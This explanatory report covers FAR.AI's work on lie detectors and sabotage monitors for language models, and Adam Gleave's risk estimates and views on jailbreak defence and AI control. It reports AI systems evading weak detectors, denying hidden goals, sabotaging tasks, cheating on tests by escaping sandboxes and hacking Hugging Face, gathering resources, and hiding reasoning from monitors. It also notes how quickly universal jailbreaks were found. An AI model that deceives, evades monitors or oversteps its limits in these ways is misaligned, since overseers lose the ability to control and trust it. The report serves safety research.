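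Even 14% is one answer in seven, far more than one might expect from a detector that misses 1% of lies. The rate is higher because the 1% was measured on lies already in the dataset, while the 14% was measured after the model had trained on judgements that favour the lies the detector missed. The arithmetic in the table therefore shows how much work reviewers would have, but it can't predict how honest the model would become.

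The researchers also tried dropping the trusted reviewers once the detector was trained and rejecting every flagged answer. This worked about as well as the full method, but only because false alarms were rare. With the detector in the table's last row, this approach would reject about 6,000 honest answers.

A more basic limitation of DolusChat is that the evidence for each lie is in the conversation, so a program that only reads the text can easily spot it and would do better than a detector that reads internal activity. The SOLiD experiments show how detectors affect training, but they don't show that catching these lies requires looking inside the model.

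### Lies that the text does not reveal

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, half of which contain a "knowing falsehood", meaning a statement that the model believes is false. The term excludes statements that are true but misleading. Most of the examples contradict something earlier in the same conversation, because those are the easiest to label. The researchers then tested whether detectors trained on these examples would also catch other, harder cases of deception.

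In one test, on sabotage, the researchers gave AI agents ordinary computer tasks and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden task the user had not asked for. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested, filled in the answer as "No" and then as "Yes", and compared the detector's readings. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that applying a detector to follow-up questions, rather than to the suspicious behaviour itself, had also come up at FAR.AI's February workshop.

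The best detectors scored 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of sabotage tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The strongest competing monitors, language models that read a transcript of the agent's actions, scored 97.7% and 97.6%. Each score is the chance that a monitor rates a random sabotage step as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing would score 50%. The difference was larger at a setting strict enough for practical use, where each monitor could wrongly flag only 1% of innocent steps. At that setting, the best detector for Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model used as a text monitor. The detectors also cost far less to run.

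The comparison was not entirely fair to the text monitors. They could not see the agents' private reasoning, where a plan is often easiest to spot. Hollinsworth and colleagues left it out deliberately, because they expect that future models' written reasoning may no longer reveal what the models are doing. Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse than the best open-weight ones because their providers blocked many of the requests. A company monitoring its own agents might be able to see their reasoning and avoid the blocked requests.

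Other tests used lies that no outside monitor could identify from the text alone. The researchers took eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another. Detectors scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the versions, and 81%, 83% and 63% on the others. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median score of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the detectors, so reading the model's internal activity added little on this test.

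One version was trained to steer people towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only if its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. When the model falsely denied having this goal to those customers, the detector caught 94% of the denials. When the instructions described a free user, the model still denied having the goal, but the detector flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may in a sense "believe" what it is saying. If so, a tester who never triggers the role in which the model pursues a hidden goal could miss that goal before release.

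Outside researchers have had less success with detectors. In *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that detectors did poorly on models with hidden goals. They also showed that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both good and bad results hard to interpret. FAR.AI's team used seven of the institute's models and got much better results, perhaps because its detectors were more complex and trained on more varied data. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five simple linear detectors tested gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, tending to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

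### Do detectors improve as models grow?

In the FIBS sabotage tests, every detector scored far lower on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones, and most scored above 90% on the largest. Scores also kept rising as the researchers added training data, with no sign of levelling off by the time they had used the whole training set. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four types of detector scored at least 98% on every model except the smallest.

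These results come from artificial situations. The sabotaging agents were following instructions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of FIBS consists of fairly simple tests or unrealistic settings. In November, FAR.AI followed FIBS with *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of more realistic scenarios in which AI agents work in several fields. Researchers can use it to train new detectors and to check whether the FIBS detectors also improve with model size in these settings. The scenarios are still entirely synthetic, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often detectors would catch a model that started deceiving people without being set up to do so.

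## How dangerous do FAR.AI's leaders think AI is, and what do they want done?

Gleave puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction, at roughly 10% over the next few decades. He thinks careful engineering could cut that to about 1% without any major research breakthrough. He has worked on defending AI systems from attack for a decade, and he used to argue that attackers would keep beating the defences. In July 2026, however, he said that defenders now have the advantage against one important kind of misuse.

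### When a model can fool its overseer

Gleave was never among the most alarmed people in his field. He explained why in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. He thought the usual arguments jumped too quickly from "a superintelligent AI exists" to "everyone dies". He saw about a 10% chance that AI safety is so hard that probably nothing would help, and a 20–30% chance that researchers would solve it by default. In the remaining cases, he thought extra safety work might make a difference. He also expected many failures to appear first in weaker systems, where researchers could study them.

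In March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave FAR.AI's best guess that a moderately well-funded attacker could exploit any machine-learning system of the time that did a non-trivial task. Image classifiers were still vulnerable after nearly a decade of work on defences, and FAR.AI's own researchers had just beaten the Go program KataGo. Defences also tended to make systems less accurate. One of the best-protected image classifiers of 2022 got 84% of ordinary images right, a level that unprotected ones had reached four years earlier.

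This is a problem for alignment because many plans rely on one model to train or check another. For example, training against a reward model pushes the main model towards whatever scores well, so it will tend to exploit any blind spots in the reward model. This can happen even if the main model isn't clever or malicious, because optimizing for high scores can uncover flaws much as an attacker would. Cutting the system off from the internet doesn't help, since the model used for training or checking still has to interact with the main model.

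FAR.AI rated this risk as high for reward models and for debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. It rated the risk as low to medium for training a model to imitate human examples, but that method stops improving at around human ability. It also considered tools that only inspect a finished model fairly safe, but a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes inspection is, in effect, training it to pass. In FAR.AI's later lie-detector experiments, models trained against weak detectors learned to evade them, as FAR.AI had predicted.

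FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It counted the problem as solved as long as nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. It saw a hopeful precedent in cryptography, where codebreakers won for a long time before designers produced ciphers that have lasted. Since FAR.AI didn't expect a solution in time, it was keenest on alignment methods that would still work if the helper models they rely on could be fooled.

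### Three levels of AI

In September 2025 Gleave gave a longer account of where he thought AI was heading. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a podcast interview, he distinguished three levels of capability:

| Level | What it could do | When Gleave expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful tools | Stand in for an expert on a specific task, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it | Already here for persuasion; one to two years for cyberattacks |
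| Powerful agents | Carry out a whole cyberattack alone, as well as the best human testers | Five to seven years, possibly two to three |
| Powerful organisations | Do everything a medium-sized company does | About 14 years, possibly five |

The last estimate comes to around 2040, and Gleave said this was where he differed most from other people. Many of them think anyone with a capable agent could simply run many copies of it as a company. Gleave expects AI's skills to remain uneven. Models do well where data is plentiful and success is easy to check, but badly at long, vague jobs like starting a business. They also need far more examples than people do. He compared them to brilliant graduates who never get past their first day at work, because they can read the documents but don't go on learning. An all-AI company would also have to beat companies whose staff use AI, so people would stay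 relevant as long as they were better at something essential.

His estimate for agents already looks too slow. Less than a year later, an OpenAI agent found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gleave's definition also required spreading to other systems and copying itself out, but the incident still fits his two-to-three-year scenario better than his five-to-seven-year one.

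He thought humanity would most likely "muddle through", with AI doing roughly what people want, a few companies and countries holding a lot of power, and most people being far richer but less influential. He compared their position to that of a European nobleman's third son, who lived well without running anything important. He saw two main ways this could go wrong. Competition could favour AI systems that suffer, if they were cheaper to run, much as it has favoured factory farming. Or countries could waste the new wealth on AI-powered conflict.

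Some researchers fear "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they control nothing. Gleave expects some of this. FAR.AI, for example, had to use AI in recruitment because it was receiving so many AI-written job applications. But he doubts that people would lose all their power this way, because a slow process gives them time to notice and respond. If AI screening led to worse hires, for instance, employers could try paid work trials or charge a dollar per application.

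That argument depends on people noticing what they are losing while they can still act. Gleave accepts that it would fail if AI systems colluded, or if a small group of people seized power amid the confusion. It would also fail if an AI became far more capable than humans within months, because laws and institutions take years to adapt.

### Why he now thinks defence can win

Gleave had partly changed his mind by the end of 2025. In *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025), he wrote that the basic approach to blocking help with weapons works for models that companies keep on their own servers, but that developers had implemented it sloppily. FAR.AI's researchers had found universal jailbreaks for Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's o3 within a week or two.

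In July 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that the balance had become "defense dominant with the right technologies". He was talking only about language models that give detailed help with harmful requests over many exchanges.

His case begins with defence in depth. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of getting past each of three layers of protection. If the layers fail independently, it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. In practice, as Gleave had said in 2025, developers often build the layers from the same underlying model, so they can all share the same weakness.

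The attacker's task is also harder than in the classic experiments on image classifiers, where one wrong answer is enough. To get serious help with a weapon, an attacker needs a model to interpret the harmful aim correctly and assist with it for thousands of words, without the model refusing or a separate monitor flagging the exchange. Developers can make the model refuse some borderline requests to be safe. Once they discover a jailbreak, they can also retrain an external filter quickly and cheaply, so a widely used jailbreak will probably stop working.

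The evidence for the change is weaker than the argument for it. Gleave says his team still needs only weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, not much longer than in late 2025. Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute had also broken every system it tested, though a newer one took much longer to break. So attacks are getting harder, but experts still succeed. Gleave acknowledges this, and thinks current safeguards deter some attackers but probably wouldn't stop a state or a rich criminal gang.

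He also makes two large exceptions. The first is dual-use work, which serves both attackers and defenders. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help analyse the attack. If developers allow such requests, some people will abuse them, so society needs stronger defences. Gleave had heard of hospitals taking more than a year to update their operating systems, and thinks they will need to update within days. In the long run he expects AI to help defenders rewrite software with fewer flaws. He is more pessimistic about biology, because nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses, and vaccines will still need trials and factories.

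The second exception is open-weight models. FAR.AI tests every leading one and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak it. Gleave wrote in 2025 that for many risks, "we're only as safe as the least safe model". On that view, if only two or three companies have strong safeguards, attackers will mostly switch to other models.

### When the model itself is the problem

The argument for defence is about people misusing a model, but the harm at Hugging Face came from a model that its developer was testing.

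Gleave sees that incident mainly as a failure of control and monitoring. The agent was trying to get the answers to a test, and researchers had watched models cheat on tests for years. OpenAI had removed the agent's cyber safeguards and may have given it an incentive to break in. It worried him that Hugging Face noticed the attack first, apparently because OpenAI had no automatic monitoring that caught it. He thought an incident at Alibaba was in some ways a closer call. Alibaba's ROME agent had mined cryptocurrency and tried to rent servers elsewhere, which looks more like gathering resources than cheating on a test.

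The companies seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken out of testing, paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. But monitoring only limits the damage from a model's bad behaviour, and that behaviour isn't confined to one poorly monitored test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

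Pelrine has studied another way oversight could fail, which is that AI systems might talk their overseers into bad decisions. *Persuasion Undermining Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that researchers disagreed widely about which of these scenarios were riskiest.

A more serious challenge to Gleave's optimism came in November. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some of the more than two dozen sources Mills spoke to thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

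If Gleave could have only one layer of defence, he would choose a monitor that reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, because models tend to reveal their plans there. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitor. If that becomes common, Gleave's preferred defence will get much weaker. The sources are anonymous and the models are not public, so outsiders can't check how often it happens.

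Gleave had already said in 2025 that he didn't know whether current methods would work beyond human-level intelligence, because people would no longer be able to judge the models' work reliably. He and the worried staff may therefore agree about where the methods fail, and the staff think the companies are already approaching that point.

### What the 10% means

Gleave's estimate is a personal judgement, and he said he finds the question hard to pin down. He and his interviewer agreed that most of the risk is avoidable. He thinks developers could remove much of it by building systems carefully, keeping a good safety culture and testing each system properly before release. He compared a catastrophe caused by neglecting known precautions to an own goal.

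The 1% figure depends on current methods continuing to work on much stronger systems, and on companies using them. Recent history counts against the second assumption. The early warnings Gleave expected in 2019 did arrive, but he says people disregarded them.

In 2019 he said that advanced AI had a 60–70% chance of posing a significant risk of harm without extra safety work, and that such work would probably bring this down to 30–40%. These numbers don't show whether he has become more or less worried since, because a "significant risk of harm" is a much lower bar than an existential catastrophe.

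David Dalrymple, known for the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, has become more optimistic. According to Gleave's interviewer, Dalrymple used to put the chance of catastrophe above 70% but now puts it below 5%, because training models to follow written principles seems to be working. Gleave, whose own estimate is about 10%, thought their views might not differ much.

Others remain much more worried, though not all give a number. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher named Marks thinks that nobody can yet align AI models reliably and that existing techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks added that more senior employees are more concerned.

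### What Gleave wants done

For open-weight models, Gleave's favourite short-term measure is to filter dangerous material out of the data used for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. A model that wasn't trained on papers about making anthrax is much less useful to someone who wants to make it. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but the practice hasn't become standard. Gleave says this is because developers don't want to change such a costly stage when their method already works.

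FAR.AI plans to test filtering on larger models. Gleave estimates that each run would cost about $100,000 for near-replicas of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and about $2 million for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super. Those are small sums for a large developer, so if the results are good, companies could hardly cite cost as a reason not to filter. But someone with enough money could train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because the skills needed for a cyberattack overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

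Gleave suggests limits on training to reduce the risk of losing control of models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, makes models more capable but can also teach them to cheat. Developers would find the point at which a training method starts to produce more cheating, stay well short of it, and reassess as their methods improve. Gleave doesn't want a fixed cap, because some kinds of reinforcement learning make models better behaved. He thinks his approach would be fairly easy technically but hard economically and politically.

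Participants at a FAR.AI workshop discussed a proposal that companies tell each other before training models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. The companies would not have to reveal their methods, but many developers were still reluctant because even giving notice might give away a trade secret. Gleave concluded that a third party will probably have to step in.

Gleave didn't name one. In 2025 he said FAR.AI had no plans to become a private regulator but would be very interested if nobody else took on the role, although it might then lose some of its ability to bring companies together. He already has some influence over official oversight: AI Frontiers lists him as an expert on the EU AI Act's Scientific Panel. He is also on the board of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

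Gleave expects that if all American companies adopted the best available safeguards, most misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. He thinks the US and China could agree on broadly similar safety standards, since neither wants terrorists to build bioweapons, and could enforce them by making access to each other's markets depend on compliance. He is much more doubtful about a joint pause, because it would need far more political agreement than exists now and because other countries could start to catch up if it lasted more than about a year.
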